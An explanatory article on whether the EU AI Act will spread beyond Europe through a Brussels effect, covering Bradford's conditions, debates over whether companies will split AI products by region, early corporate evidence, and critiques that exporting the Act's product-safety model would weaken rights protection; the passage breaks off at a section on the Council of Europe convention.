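# Skeptics of a Brussels effect for the EU AI Act

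## What is the Brussels effect, and why was the AI Act expected to have one?

The Brussels effect is the spread of European Union rules beyond the EU through the pull of its market, without a treaty or coercion by the EU. Anu Bradford, who teaches law at Columbia University, introduced the term in "The Brussels Effect," a 2012 article in the *Northwestern University Law Review*, and expanded the argument into a book of the same name in 2020. The usual example is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which large American technology companies apply to users outside Europe. When the EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, many of the law's supporters expected it to spread the same way. Some legal scholars and policy analysts think it will not, and some think its spread would do harm.

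### How EU rules travel

In *Exporting Standards* (2014), a shorter version of the original article, Bradford describes how the EU can get foreigners to follow its rules without negotiating a treaty or making threats. The EU regulates only its own market, but foreign companies must meet its standard to sell there. Once a company has paid to do so, using that standard everywhere often costs less than using several. Bradford speaks of "involuntary incentives", since many companies would prefer a laxer standard but comply because leaving the EU would cost them more.

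The idea extends an older one, the "California effect". Companies that wanted to sell in California had to meet its strict consumer and environmental standards, and economies of scale gave them a reason to build everything to those standards. Bradford's main addition was to work out when this happens. Five conditions have to hold together:

1. The market has to be so large and rich that foreign companies cannot afford to leave it. Few global internet companies could give up their European users, so they accepted the GDPR.
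2. The regulator needs capacity, meaning institutions with the expertise and powers to write rules and enforce them. Data protection shows how thin this can get. Bradford, in *Platform Strategies 2025 Closing Keynote*, put the Irish regulator's budget at $9 million when the GDPR took effect. The US technology companies it supervises from Dublin make that much every ten minutes.
3. The rules have to be stringent enough that meeting them also satisfies other countries' laws. A company that meets the GDPR's demanding standard has usually met laxer privacy laws along the way.
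4. The rules have to aim at an inelastic target, one that cannot escape by moving elsewhere. Capital can flee a strict regulator. The GDPR protects people in the EU, and a company cannot relocate its customers.
5. The company's product or conduct has to be non-divisible: the law, the technology or the economics must make it hard to keep one standard for Europe and another for everyone else. The GDPR requires "privacy by design", which pushes companies to build the strict settings into the product itself.

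Bradford argues that all the conditions must be met, so a skeptic needs to show only that one is not. Skeptics usually dispute the fifth. In *The European Union in a globalised world*, an interview about the book, Bradford (2021) says that this condition "does the most analytical work", because it explains why companies follow one rule globally in some fields and exploit the differences between countries in others.

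Bradford describes several sources of non-divisibility. Legal non-divisibility is clearest in merger control. Two global companies cannot merge in one country and stay separate in the next, so the strictest authority effectively decides for all of them. Technical non-divisibility arises when a company cannot easily separate its services by region, and economic non-divisibility arises when it could but would lose too much in economies of scale. Bradford also counts companies that could split their products but choose not to, because they want a single global brand or do not want to tell customers elsewhere that Europeans get better treatment. This last source is weaker than the others because a company can change its mind about its image much faster than it can rebuild its systems.

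### What the GDPR precedent consists of

Bradford uses the term "de facto Brussels effect" for companies applying EU rules outside the EU although no law there requires it, and "de jure Brussels effect" for other jurisdictions passing laws modelled on EU rules. The GDPR has produced both. In the 2025 keynote, Bradford even said that all the leading US technology companies use the GDPR as their global privacy policy. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) names the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 and Brazil's data protection law of 2020 as laws that the GDPR inspired.

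The connection between the two is less settled. In the 2014 article, corporate practice leads to legislation because exporters that already meet the EU standard lobby their own governments to impose it on domestic competitors too. By 2021 Bradford had a broader list of mechanisms. Foreign governments also copy EU law because it is detailed and available in many languages, so a country with a small civil service can adopt it more easily than it could write its own.

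It looks doubtful that companies led other countries to adopt laws like the GDPR. Ben Crum, a political scientist at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, points to countries' desire to keep data flowing to and from the EU, a motive that has little to do with lobbying by exporters. If he is right, companies and governments followed the GDPR for different reasons, and a new EU law could influence one group without the other.

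### Four meanings of one term

Some of the disagreement about the AI Act is about words. The independent scholar Graham Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, complains that people use "the Brussels effect" loosely, and separates four things it can mean:

- extraterritorial application, where an EU law itself imposes duties on people and companies abroad for actions that have effects in the EU;
- emulation, where legislatures elsewhere copy a significant part of an EU law (Greenleaf's example for the AI Act is Chile);
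- de facto adoption by companies, which he regards as Bradford's own and innovative meaning (his example is the American AI developer Anthropic);
- adoption through international agreements and technical standards, such as a Council of Europe convention or an ISO standard, which countries then write into their own rules.

Greenleaf insists that the GDPR's spread through foreign legislation belongs under emulation, and that Bradford's de facto effect did not cause it.

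According to AI World's *Notable AI Research Papers* (2026), the AI Act covers any company whose AI systems or outputs are used in the EU's single market, wherever the company is based. Bradford's theory concerns effects beyond this legal obligation. For example, an American company might sell software for screening job applicants to employers in Germany and Texas. The Act directly binds the company in its German sales. If the company also gives Texan employers the version built for EU law, though no Texan law requires it, that is a de facto Brussels effect. If Texas then passes a similar law, that is a de jure Brussels effect.

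The AI Act imposes duties on companies outside the EU, though whether the EU can enforce them abroad is a separate question. If this extraterritorial scope counts as a Brussels effect, it is hard to deny that the Act has one. The skeptics' claims are only interesting if the term means more than that.

### What the Act regulates, and which parts apply

Four groups of rules matter for the debate.

The Act prohibits some practices outright, on the ground that they are especially harmful or violate fundamental rights.

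The Act then sets demanding requirements for high-risk AI systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are used in fields such as hiring, education, critical infrastructure or border control. Others are safety components of regulated products such as medical devices or lifts, or are such products themselves. Providers of high-risk systems have to manage risks, meet quality criteria for their data, keep technical documentation and run a quality management system. They also need a conformity assessment, a check (often by the provider itself) that the system meets the legal requirements. Harmonised standards, written by European standards bodies at the European Commission's request, are supposed to supply the technical detail, and a provider that follows them is presumed to comply.

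The transparency duties are lighter. They apply to deepfakes and to chatbots and other systems that deal directly with people, and they require AI-generated content to be marked so that machines can detect it.

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as large language models. Their providers must, among other things, respect copyright holders' reservations of rights and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *AI Act greenlighted by the Council of the EU*.

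The AI Act's timetable has changed since most of the literature on the Brussels effect appeared. In November 2025 the Commission proposed an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Parliament and Council reached political agreement in May 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, and the Council gave its final approval on 29 June. The resulting law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on 27 July. Most of the high-risk rules would otherwise have started to apply on 2 August 2026, and accounts that still give that date are outdated. The dates below for rules that already apply come from *AI Act update* by FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation, and the later dates come from the Omnibus itself.

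| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Original prohibitions; duty to promote AI literacy among staff |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; penalties |
| 2 December 2026 | New prohibitions on AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; machine-readable marking for generative systems already on the market before August 2026 |
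| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses, such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |

The law firm Reed Smith writes in *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* that formal enforcement of the duties for general-purpose models also began that day. So in December 2026 the prohibitions, the transparency duties and the rules for general-purpose models apply, but the high-risk rules do not.

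The EU gave practical reasons for the delay. Standards were late, member states had been slow to set up their authorities, and, according to recital 40 of the Omnibus, keeping the old date would have significantly raised compliance costs. The Omnibus also narrowed the Act in places. For example, it removed machinery from the Act's direct scope and left the equivalent safety requirements to machinery law.

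A less noticed provision concerns systems already on sale. If a provider has lawfully placed even one unit of a high-risk system on the EU market before the new dates, it can go on selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, so long as the design does not change significantly. (Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 regardless.)

No company has yet had a legal duty to meet the Act's high-risk requirements inside the EU, let alone a reason to extend them elsewhere for the sake of uniformity. For now, any evidence that these requirements have a de facto effect can only show companies preparing for them. The effect can be tested directly for the rules on general-purpose models and transparency.

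### The ambition and the forecast

EU institutions openly wanted the Act to have influence abroad. On the day the Act received final approval, the Council of the EU's press release *AI Act* (2024) called it the first law of its kind in the world and said it "can set a global standard for AI regulation". Crum finds that EU policymakers had by then adopted the logic of the Brussels effect when presenting their own policies. He cites a 2021 piece that Bradford wrote with Margrethe Vestager, then the Commission's executive vice-president for digital policy.

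In 2014 Bradford described the EU's influence abroad as largely an inadvertent by-product of building a single market at home. By 2021 she thought EU institutions had noticed that this influence was useful, because global reach makes the rules look more legitimate and reassures European companies that their foreign competitors face the same costs. But none of the five conditions requires the EU to want a global standard, so the Council's hopes are weak evidence that the AI Act will become one.

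There were better grounds for expecting an effect. The EU market was still large, and the Act protects people in the EU, so companies that serve them cannot avoid it by moving elsewhere. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) expected the EU's AI rules to be among the first, strictest and most comprehensive of any major jurisdiction, and were fairly confident that these rules would be influential. The policy analyst Alex Engler, writing the same year, expected much more variation between kinds of AI.

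Bradford herself leaned towards optimism. Her 2023 book *Digital Empires* compares an American model of technology regulation that relies on markets, a Chinese one that serves the state and a European one built on rights. She writes, in a passage Crum quotes, that "Artificial intelligence may well be the next frontier of the Brussels Effect", and she expects the European model to prevail over the American one among democracies. Crum fairly criticizes the basis for this, since Bradford finished writing before the EU had adopted the final Act and the book does not mention ChatGPT or any other large language model.

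Her later statements are more guarded. In the October 2025 keynote, she left open whether other countries would follow the Act and whether companies would comply with it outside the EU. She named weak enforcement and American tariff threats as obstacles. In an interview with the consultancy Sogeti, after the Commission proposed the Omnibus, she went further: "I think the high-water mark of Europe's regulatory leadership is behind us." She said that companies used to adopt the toughest standard everywhere to keep things simple, but that this standard now "might earn them punishment elsewhere", and some may run different configurations in different regions.

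This looks more like a report that the theory's conditions have weakened than a rejection of the theory. Separate regional versions make a product divisible, and a Commission that reopens its own law is less willing to regulate strictly. The 2014 article partly anticipated this by predicting that the main check on EU regulatory power would come from inside the EU. But its claim that foreign governments could do little about that power has held up poorly.

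### Two separate doubts

Skeptics of a Brussels effect for the AI Act doubt different things. Some expect the Act to spread little beyond Europe, because companies can comply only there or because foreign legislatures will write different rules. The legal scholar Marco Almada takes this view in *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?*, which argues that the EU's influence over AI rules will be limited.

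The other doubt is whether the Act's influence abroad would be beneficial. Almada and Anca Radu argued in 2024 that the Act relies on a product-safety model ill-suited to protecting fundamental rights, so spreading it abroad would spread that weakness too. Someone can hold both doubts, as Almada does, but they call for different evidence. Counting product versions and foreign statutes can show how far the Act has spread, but judging whether it protects people better requires examining what its rules do for, say, someone whom an AI system has wrongly turned down for a job.

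## Will companies follow the Act worldwide or make separate versions for Europe?

Engler expected that whether companies applied the Act worldwide would depend on the kind of AI. In Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* (2022), he examined the draft Act's main provisions and tried to predict how each would affect what companies do outside Europe. He concluded that the EU would strongly influence some markets but would not set a worldwide standard alone.

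### Factories, platforms and chatbots

Engler thought the Brussels effect was clearest for AI in products that the EU already regulates, such as medical devices and lifts. Their makers have to pass a conformity assessment before selling in Europe, and the Act adds requirements for the AI inside the product. In Engler's account, a second version of the product needs its own production line, tests and safety checks, so many exporters will build everything to the EU standard. They then have a reason to press their own governments for matching laws.

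He was more doubtful about software, because "code is far more flexible" than a factory process. For AI in human services, such as hiring, education and credit, he thought the result would depend on whether the system is part of an international platform.

Engler used LinkedIn as his example of a platform. Its systems for placing job advertisements and recommending candidates learn from one worldwide network of users, and LinkedIn cannot easily separate out the European part. If another country passed conflicting rules, LinkedIn might have to keep two sets of records, reduce bias by two different measures or change how the site works from place to place. Engler therefore expected LinkedIn and its owner, Microsoft, to follow the Act globally and to oppose conflicting laws elsewhere.

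A contractor that builds hiring models for individual employers already makes separate models for different jobs, and often for different languages. Engler expected such a company to follow the Act for its European models and choose which of the requirements to apply to the rest. It might store performance logs everywhere, since it has to build the logging system anyway and the logs are useful. It would be less likely to pay for careful data cleaning, human oversight and quality management on models that no regulator would inspect.

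Some products fall in between. A vendor of employee-management software might comply everywhere so that multinational clients can use one system, or it might charge more for use in the EU.

Engler expected most websites with chatbots to tell visitors worldwide that they are talking to an AI system, because adding the notice is trivial. He made an exception for smartphone apps, because many already come in national versions. The notice would be one of the Act's least important effects abroad, though among the most visible.

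Engler worked from a draft that did not yet contain the rules for general-purpose AI models, so his three categories leave out the duties of companies that develop large language models. He was also forecasting corporate behavior, which he called a risky exercise.

### When a second version pays

Siegmann and Anderljung, who were more confident than Engler of a wide effect, treat the decision as a comparison of costs. A company that already has a compliant product for the EU will sell it elsewhere too if:

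*extra compliance costs abroad + profit lost abroad < cost of duplicating the product + cost of telling customers apart + cost of meeting foreign rules separately*

Complying with the Act outside Europe can increase a company's profits there. In Australia and New Zealand, for example, buyers take the EU's CE mark as a sign of quality, so a company might gain customers by complying.

The cost of making a separate version for Europe depends largely on how early in development the two versions have to split. Siegmann and Anderljung call a split near the start "early forking". If an EU rule changes what data a developer may use to train a model, a separate version for other markets needs its own dataset and training run. If the rule changes only the interface, the versions can share almost everything. Tesla, for instance, restricted its Autopilot driver-assistance system in Europe with a software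 update, without changing its cars elsewhere.

Costs that grow with the number of customers give companies a reason to make separate versions for Europe. Siegmann and Anderljung cite an estimate that a quality management system costs €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. A company that has one for Europe can probably extend it to other markets cheaply, but human oversight may need more staff for every new customer. Siegmann and Anderljung estimate that the EU accounts for 5% to 20% of worldwide AI spending, so a cost that rises in line with sales would be at least four times as large outside the EU as inside it.

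Two hypothetical companies show how these costs can lead to different decisions. A retailer with a chatbot on its website already shows European visitors the required notice. A software vendor builds 100 hiring models a year, 20 for employers in the EU and 80 for employers elsewhere. Checking data, testing and arranging oversight costs the vendor a hypothetical €10,000 per model.

| Decision | Extra cost of complying worldwide | Extra cost of a separate approach | Cheaper choice |
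|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot notice, customers indifferent | €0 | €5,000 to detect locations and maintain two pages | Worldwide |
| Chatbot notice, some customers put off | €10,000 in lost profit | €5,000 | Separate |
| Regional hiring models, full requirements | 80 × €10,000 = €800,000 | €50,000 to run two procedures | Separate |
| Regional hiring models, logging only | 80 × €100 = €8,000 | €20,000 to run two logging systems | Worldwide |
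| One shared hiring model for all 100 employers | €800,000 for oversight and checks | €2,000,000 to train and maintain a second model | Worldwide |

The hiring vendor splits its models because it was already making them separately. Once all the employers share one model, the same €800,000 is the cheaper option. The logging row shows why a company may follow part of the Act worldwide and the rest only in Europe.

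With the chatbot, both costs are so small that customers' reactions decide the matter. The two analyses really differ here. Engler thought companies were unlikely to build a separate chatbot for Europeans. Siegmann and Anderljung reply that companies would not need to, since a website can check visitors' IP addresses and leave out the notice for those outside Europe. They expect the notice to spread only if people outside Europe come to see disclosure as a mark of honesty, or resent getting less of it than Europeans.

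The Act's own data rules could also limit its influence outside Europe. They require the data used to develop a high-risk system to suit the place where people will use the system. If regulators took this to mean training on European data, companies would have to build separate models for Europe and would have much less reason to apply the Act's data rules to their other models.

### How much of the dispute is about wording?

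Engler and Anderljung discussed their differences in *Policy Debate*, an online event held by the Berlin think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung in November 2022. Anderljung suspected that they might agree on the substance and "just disagree about how to summarize our views", and he was largely right.

Both men expected medical device manufacturers to build one product for the world. But Engler pointed out that American manufacturers depend on the European market and have long helped to shape its standards. They had also coped with a much bigger change, the first overhaul of EU device rules in 20 years. He doubted that the EU would be setting the new rules unilaterally, and called whether this still counts as a Brussels effect "a definitional issue". If the term means that EU rules spread because companies want to sell in the EU, devices qualify even if Americans helped to shape the rules.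 Engler's definition is narrower, because it also requires the EU to have set the rules on its own.

They also broadly agreed about hiring and worker management. Asked about Uber, both said the outcome would depend on whether the company uses one system to allocate rides everywhere or many local ones. In their report's summary, Siegmann and Anderljung list worker management among the areas most likely to see a de facto effect, but in the detailed discussion they say they are unsure, partly because the traits of a good employee may vary by region. They accept Engler's argument about LinkedIn for requirements that change the underlying system, but add that LinkedIn could meet other requirements, such as human oversight, in Europe alone.

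The sharpest disagreement came late in the debate, over what were then called foundation models, the large models on which other companies build products. Member states had proposed bringing them into the Act. Engler called the proposal "deeply confused". He argued that these models have too many uses for general standards to make any particular use safer, and that most of the responsibility should fall on the company that uses a model for a high-risk purpose. Anderljung thought the proposal was moving in the right direction. He compared the models to utilities, since a security flaw in one could affect everything built on it. Their dispute was about what the law should regulate, but it also affects whether companies are likely to make separate versions for Europe, because rules for a shared model apply to the earlier stage of development, where a second version costs most.

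### Do general-purpose models divide easily?

The EU did add rules for these models, and later writers disagree about whether companies can confine them to Europe. Almada and Radu think that shared infrastructure discourages EU-only versions. Few companies have the data and computing power to train the largest models. Most others build on those companies' components or finished models, so they cannot easily make a European version of the parts they did not build. Even the large developers may find two versions too expensive. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* is skeptical overall, but it allows that if a few large companies build a single version to EU specifications, their customers will inherit it.

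Crum reaches the opposite conclusion, that AI applications are "far from non-divisible". A social network becomes more useful as more people join it, so its owner has a reason to avoid splitting it into separate versions. Crum thinks AI applications work more like plug-ins, because customers can replace one model with another and intermediaries such as software developers and carmakers adapt models to particular uses. He therefore expects a fragmented market in which providers can easily offer different versions in different places.

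Part of this conflict disappears once models are distinguished from applications. A bank can adapt its customer-service assistant for France without anyone retraining the underlying model. But Crum is too quick to draw conclusions about divisibility from network effects. A model with no network effects can still be very expensive to train twice. He also gives cars and medical technology as examples of devices in which providers can easily vary the AI, but Engler, like Siegmann and Anderljung, thought these kinds of product were the hardest to split. Tesla's update suggests that Crum has a point about software features in cars. His point is weaker for a medical device if the maker would have to repeat its safety studies.

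Some duties for general-purpose models are also easier to confine to Europe than others. A developer that wants to respect European copyright reservations only in Europe has to train two models. A summary of training content is public everywhere once the developer publishes it. Restrictions on what a model may produce are easier to limit to Europe because, as Anderljung noted in the debate, a company can change the filter on a model's outputs without changing the model.

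Some duties concern the company as a whole. Developers can voluntarily follow the general-purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the Code requires providers of the riskiest models to decide who oversees, owns, monitors and independently checks the risks, to give these people money, staff and computing power, and to promote a healthy risk culture. A company would probably struggle to maintain a separate risk culture for the European version of a model.

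### What companies have done so far

The broadest evidence comes from *Responsible AI in Practice* (2026), which the Thomson Reuters Foundation produced with UNESCO. The foundation collected public documents from 2,972 large companies around the world and used a language model to record what they disclosed about AI. Staff checked at least a tenth of the sample. Of these companies, 13% say they follow a formal framework for governing AI, and 53% of those name the AI Act. The next most often named were the risk framework of the US standards institute NIST (12%) and the international ISO/IEC standards (10%).

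Hajdari's Euronews article *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* reports the foundation's finding that 47% of the companies citing the Act are headquartered outside the EU. The foundation describes this as a visible but "not yet broad-based" Brussels effect.

Thirteen percent of the 2,972 companies is about 386. About 205 of those cite the Act, and about 96 of the 205 are based outside the EU, so foreign companies that cite the Act make up roughly 3% of the sample. About 34 of the 96 (35%) are American. The sample has 676 companies from Europe excluding the UK, so at least 16% of the EU companies cite the Act, compared with about 4% of the others.

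Citing the Act is also much easier than complying with it. In the foundation's data, which record what companies say about themselves, only 12.4% of companies in the full sample report a policy to ensure that a human oversees their AI systems, the kind of measure the Act will require for high-risk uses.

The Act covers any company that sells AI systems in the EU, wherever it is headquartered. Hajdari's article opens with the claim that nearly half of the companies citing the Act have no legal obligation to follow it, but any that sell AI systems in the EU are covered, and their references to the Act may describe only their European business. To find a de facto effect, the foundation would need to know whether these companies use the same procedures for products that never reach the EU.

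The Code of Practice should be a better test, since the rules behind it already apply. Hajdari reports that Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and xAI have aligned with parts of it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that the chief executives of leading European companies asked that same month for a two-year pause in applying the Act and the Code. Companies that want the rules paused in Europe seem unlikely to follow them voluntarily elsewhere.

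A company that signs the Code may not follow it, even in Europe. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* describes companies that published only a paragraph or two about their training data, where the Act requires a proper summary, and questions whether some signatories mean to keep their commitments. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties only later, in August 2026, and enforcement has started slowly. At the end of that month, the Commission's AI Office could demand information and access to models but had not pursued any company for misconduct, according to Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026). Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

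Some American companies responded to earlier EU technology laws by redesigning only their European services, according to *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times. The article argues that AI will be different because running separate governance systems for different markets would be too complex and legally risky, but it gives no examples.

However, a company can avoid the cost of a second version by withholding its product from Europe, an option that the argument about early forking can obscure. Apple kept its Apple Intelligence features off iPhones in the EU until spring 2025 and blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large platforms. In April 2025 Meta released its Llama 4 models under terms that gave no license to people or companies based in the EU. It had earlier complained about the unpredictability of European regulation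 in general. Neither case shows how companies respond to the AI Act in particular. But Meta withheld a general-purpose model, the kind of product that should be hardest to divide, by changing the license. Withholding a product means losing European business, so this option becomes more attractive if complying costs more or the European market matters less.

### Who writes the standards?

Engler's reservation about regulated products was that the EU would require rules for the AI in them but would not write those rules alone. The European bodies that write the harmonised standards have worked closely with international ones for decades. Engler expected exporters to use that connection to protect their sales, and foreign governments to use it too, pointing to the standards group in the EU-US Trade and Technology Council. Crum agrees that the two main European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are too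 closely tied to global networks for the EU to set standards alone.

This kind of influence could help the Act's requirements spread beyond Europe. If a harmonised standard closely matches an international one, a manufacturer in Japan or the United States can adopt it worldwide at little extra cost. The EU would then get wider compliance with rules it had less say in.

The rules for AI in regulated products start last, in August 2028, so nobody can check Engler's clearest case until then. The Code of Practice is not a harmonised standard, but its drafting gives an early hint. OpenAI and Google applied to join the drafting groups, and Amazon offered its expertise, according to *Tech giants push to dilute Europe's AI Act*, a Reuters story in The News International. That fits Engler's expectation that foreign companies would get involved early.

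The law firm King & Spalding sees less room for outsiders. Its *Reading Between the Lines* warns foreign providers that the standards process, like the Act's regulators, is geared mainly toward EU-based stakeholders. This may be a bigger obstacle for a small foreign company than for Google, which has large European operations. Working through foreign governments looks less promising than in 2022, now that Washington has turned to threatening tariffs over EU technology rules.

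In the 2022 debate, Engler said that standards bodies dominated by the private sector should not write the rules for AI in hiring, education and finance. He suggested that a central EU board or a group of national regulators write them instead.

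## What happens to fundamental rights if the Act's product-safety model spreads?

Engler's objection to letting private standards bodies write the rules for hiring is part of a wider criticism of the Act. Almada and Radu think the Act's product-safety model protects rights poorly. They argue that exporting it would weaken protection around the world for the values the EU wanted its rules to spread, a harm they call a "Brussels side-effect."

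### Why a law about rights took the form of product law

The EU can legislate only where its member states have given it power in the treaties. It has specific powers over data protection and discrimination but no general power over fundamental rights, and its Charter of Fundamental Rights does not create one. A law on AI in every sector therefore needed another legal basis. Apart from a few rules on police uses, which rest on the data protection power, the AI Act rests on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. This article lets the EU harmonise national rules to make its internal market work.

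The EU based the AI Act on its product-safety framework, the combination of legal requirements, conformity assessment and technical standards it had used for decades. Almada and Radu think this was a reasonable response to the EU's constraints. Many manufacturers already knew the system, and its mechanisms for coordinating national authorities might avoid the GDPR's enforcement problems.

The treaties explain why the AI Act is a market law, but they did not require lawmakers to treat AI systems as products. The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, is also based on Article 114 and is not a product-safety law.

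Kaminski (2026), who explains the Act to American lawyers, examines the consequences of treating AI systems as products rather than bureaucratic processes. If a welfare office uses software to pick out claims for investigation, product law focuses on whether the software meets its requirements. Someone the office wrongly accuses of fraud may care more about whether officials ever overrule the software and how to appeal.

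### What likelihood times severity misses

The Act defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Almada and Radu read this as multiplying the two, the usual method in product safety. The method suits lifts, because engineers can count failures and injuries, but it works badly for harms that nobody can sensibly quantify, such as a loss of dignity, and for small harms that accumulate.

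A hypothetical case shows the second problem. Suppose 1,000 qualified people each apply to 40 employers, all of which use the same screening system. The system wrongly rejects 5% of applications. If losing one interview has a severity of 1, the risk per application is:

*0.05 × 1 = 0.05*

This comes to 2,000 lost interviews across 40,000 applications. If the errors fall at random, each applicant loses about two interviews out of 40, which is a nuisance. But suppose the system marks people down for a long gap in employment, and 50 of the 1,000 applicants have such a gap because of illness. Those 50 lose all 40 interviews, and nobody else loses any. The error rate is still 5% and the formula still gives 0.05 per application, although 50 people can no longer find work in their field. If being shut out of an occupation has a severity of 500, the real total is 50 × 500 = 25,000, more than twelve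 times the formula's total.

A careful provider could fix this by measuring harm per person instead of per application. That would be much harder if the 40 employers bought from 40 vendors whose systems had all learned the same pattern from similar data. Each vendor manages the risks of its own product, and none would know that the same people were losing every time.

A provider has to reduce a system's risks, but may then accept those that remain if it judges them acceptable. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) calls this "the idiom of product safety, not a bill of rights." In a human-rights case, a court would consider whether the treatment of a particular person was justified, however few others had suffered it, so even a correct total of the system's risks would not settle whether it respects rights.

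Almada and Radu also object to who interprets the requirements. The Act tells providers of high-risk systems to look for biases in their data that could harm fundamental rights, but it does not say which differences between groups are acceptable. Engineers have to make that legal judgement and build it into software. Large systems are slow to change, so a wrong interpretation can last for years. Harmonised standards could guide engineers, but private or semi-private bodies write these in technical language, with little public access. Kaminski describes the result as a "legal exoskeleton", hard law around softer technical standards, and thinks it threatens the rules' substance and legitimacy.

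Almada and Petit (2025) develop this critique further in *The EU AI Act*, an article in the *Common Market Law Review*. They argue that the Act combines two legal traditions, product safety and fundamental rights, and can fail if it ignores the structural differences between them. One of their themes is path dependence, the tendency of institutions to keep working as they did before. An authority that has spent years checking machinery, for instance, may be slow to recognise discrimination. Almada and Petit also warn that the mixture could deliver too little of both product safety and rights protection.

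Some scholars accept part of this criticism but still defend the Act's approach. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) describes the management of risks to rights as immature compared with that of risks to health and safety, and proposes that regulators learn quickly as they apply the Act. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) goes further, presenting the Act as a model of risk-based regulation and drawing analogies with aviation, pharmaceuticals and welfare systems. The aviation and pharmaceutical analogies do not help much here, because most of the harm in those fields is physical and countable, and Almada and Radu's objection is about harm that is not. The learning argument is better, but it depends on regulators who can detect such harm and on a willingness to revise standards after companies have built products around them.

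### What Article 27 and other EU laws add

Article 27 deals most directly with this problem. It requires some deployers (organisations that use a high-risk system) to assess the system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. They must describe who the system is likely to affect, how it could harm them, how people will oversee it and what will happen if something goes wrong.

The Article 27 duty falls mainly on public bodies and private providers of public services, but it also covers companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. It does not cover an ordinary private employer that screens applicants, so it would not help most of the 50 people in the example. The duty does not apply until December 2027.

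Those applicants would have other protection in the EU. Parona (2025), in *The CoE Framework Convention on AI and the EU AI Act*, points to Article 86, which can entitle a person to a clear explanation of a decision based on a high-risk system's output. National bodies that protect fundamental rights can also demand a provider's documentation and ask for tests of the system. De Conca, in *Retroactive Implementation*, counts "the absence of rights for individuals" among the Act's defects. That is slightly too strong, because Article 86 can give people a right to an explanation, though not to a new decision or compensation.

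The applicants would look to other laws for those. The GDPR restricts decisions that a machine makes alone, and EU equality law bars employers from discriminating on grounds such as disability, which might cover a career gap caused by illness. These laws are a good reply to anyone who judges the AI Act as if it were Europe's only protection against harmful AI.

It is a weaker reply to Almada and Radu, because these other laws do not come with the product when it is sold abroad. A Texan employer that buys the European version of a screening system gets software that the vendor has tested and documented to EU standards, but the employer's job applicants have only the protections of American law, not those of Article 86, the GDPR or Europe's equality directives.

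### Strict, but not about everything

These gaps also matter for whether the Act spreads at all, because they affect its stringency, one of Bradford's five conditions for a Brussels effect. In February 2024, Almada and Radu found that the Act only partly meets this condition. They judged its prohibitions and its rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk (the most capable ones) stricter than other countries' practice, but found its rules for high-risk systems stricter only on matters that product-safety law already covers.

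The Act is not especially strict about most AI systems. The Commission estimated in 2021 that 85% to 95% of AI systems in the EU would not pose enough risk to need special rules. Some other jurisdictions have proposed tougher rules for some of these systems, such as the recommender systems that choose what people see online. A company that complies with the Act may also have more to do in countries that legislate on rights directly.

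Providers can also take some systems out of the high-risk category themselves, under an exception that Stoyanova (2025) examines in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. A system in a listed field such as asylum does not count as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs only "a narrow procedural task" or prepares material for a human assessment. The exception does not cover systems that profile people. For a tool that helps officials examine asylum claims, the test is whether the tool itself poses a significant risk, even though the final refusal could harm the applicant. Stoyanova finds the boundaries ambiguous, and providers can apply the exception without outside confirmation.

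Almada and Radu still expect a limited Brussels effect. They think the EU's standard for high-risk AI will probably shape how the world governs these systems. They do not expect companies to apply the EU's prohibitions outside the EU, since a company can keep selling a banned system wherever it remains legal.

Almada and Radu object mainly to what the Act would spread. Commentators who cite them simply as predicting failure leave this out. Bradford presents the Brussels effect as an alternative to a race to the bottom, because strict rules pull other countries' standards up. Almada and Radu reply that a strict law can also spread a narrow idea of what needs protecting.

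### How the weakness could travel

They see it happening mainly through companies. Because the EU has a reputation for strict regulation, buyers and the public may take conformity with the Act as proof that a system respects people's rights. Developers will concentrate on what the standards list and give less attention to goals that nobody has turned into technical requirements. The Texan employer, for example, might see the vendor's European paperwork and not ask what happens to applicants with career gaps.

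Legislatures could spread the same weakness if countries with little technical expertise copy the Act, including its gaps. Almada and Radu consider this less likely. Most governments' powers are less limited than the EU's, so they can add individual rights to a product-safety law, as Brazil's AI bill seeks to do, or choose another model.

Whether people end up worse off depends on what they would have had otherwise. Job applicants in a country with no rules on AI probably gain if a vendor starts testing its data for bias, even if the test is incomplete. They lose only if the Act's model displaces something better, such as an employer's own audit or a stronger bill. Almada and Radu give plausible reasons to expect this, but their main case study is a treaty, and they give no example of a company or national legislature dropping something better for the Act's model.

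### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe is a human-rights organisation of 46 countries. It is separate from the EU, though every EU member belongs to it. In 2019 it began work on a convention on AI, and it did not need to present human rights as a matter of market integration.

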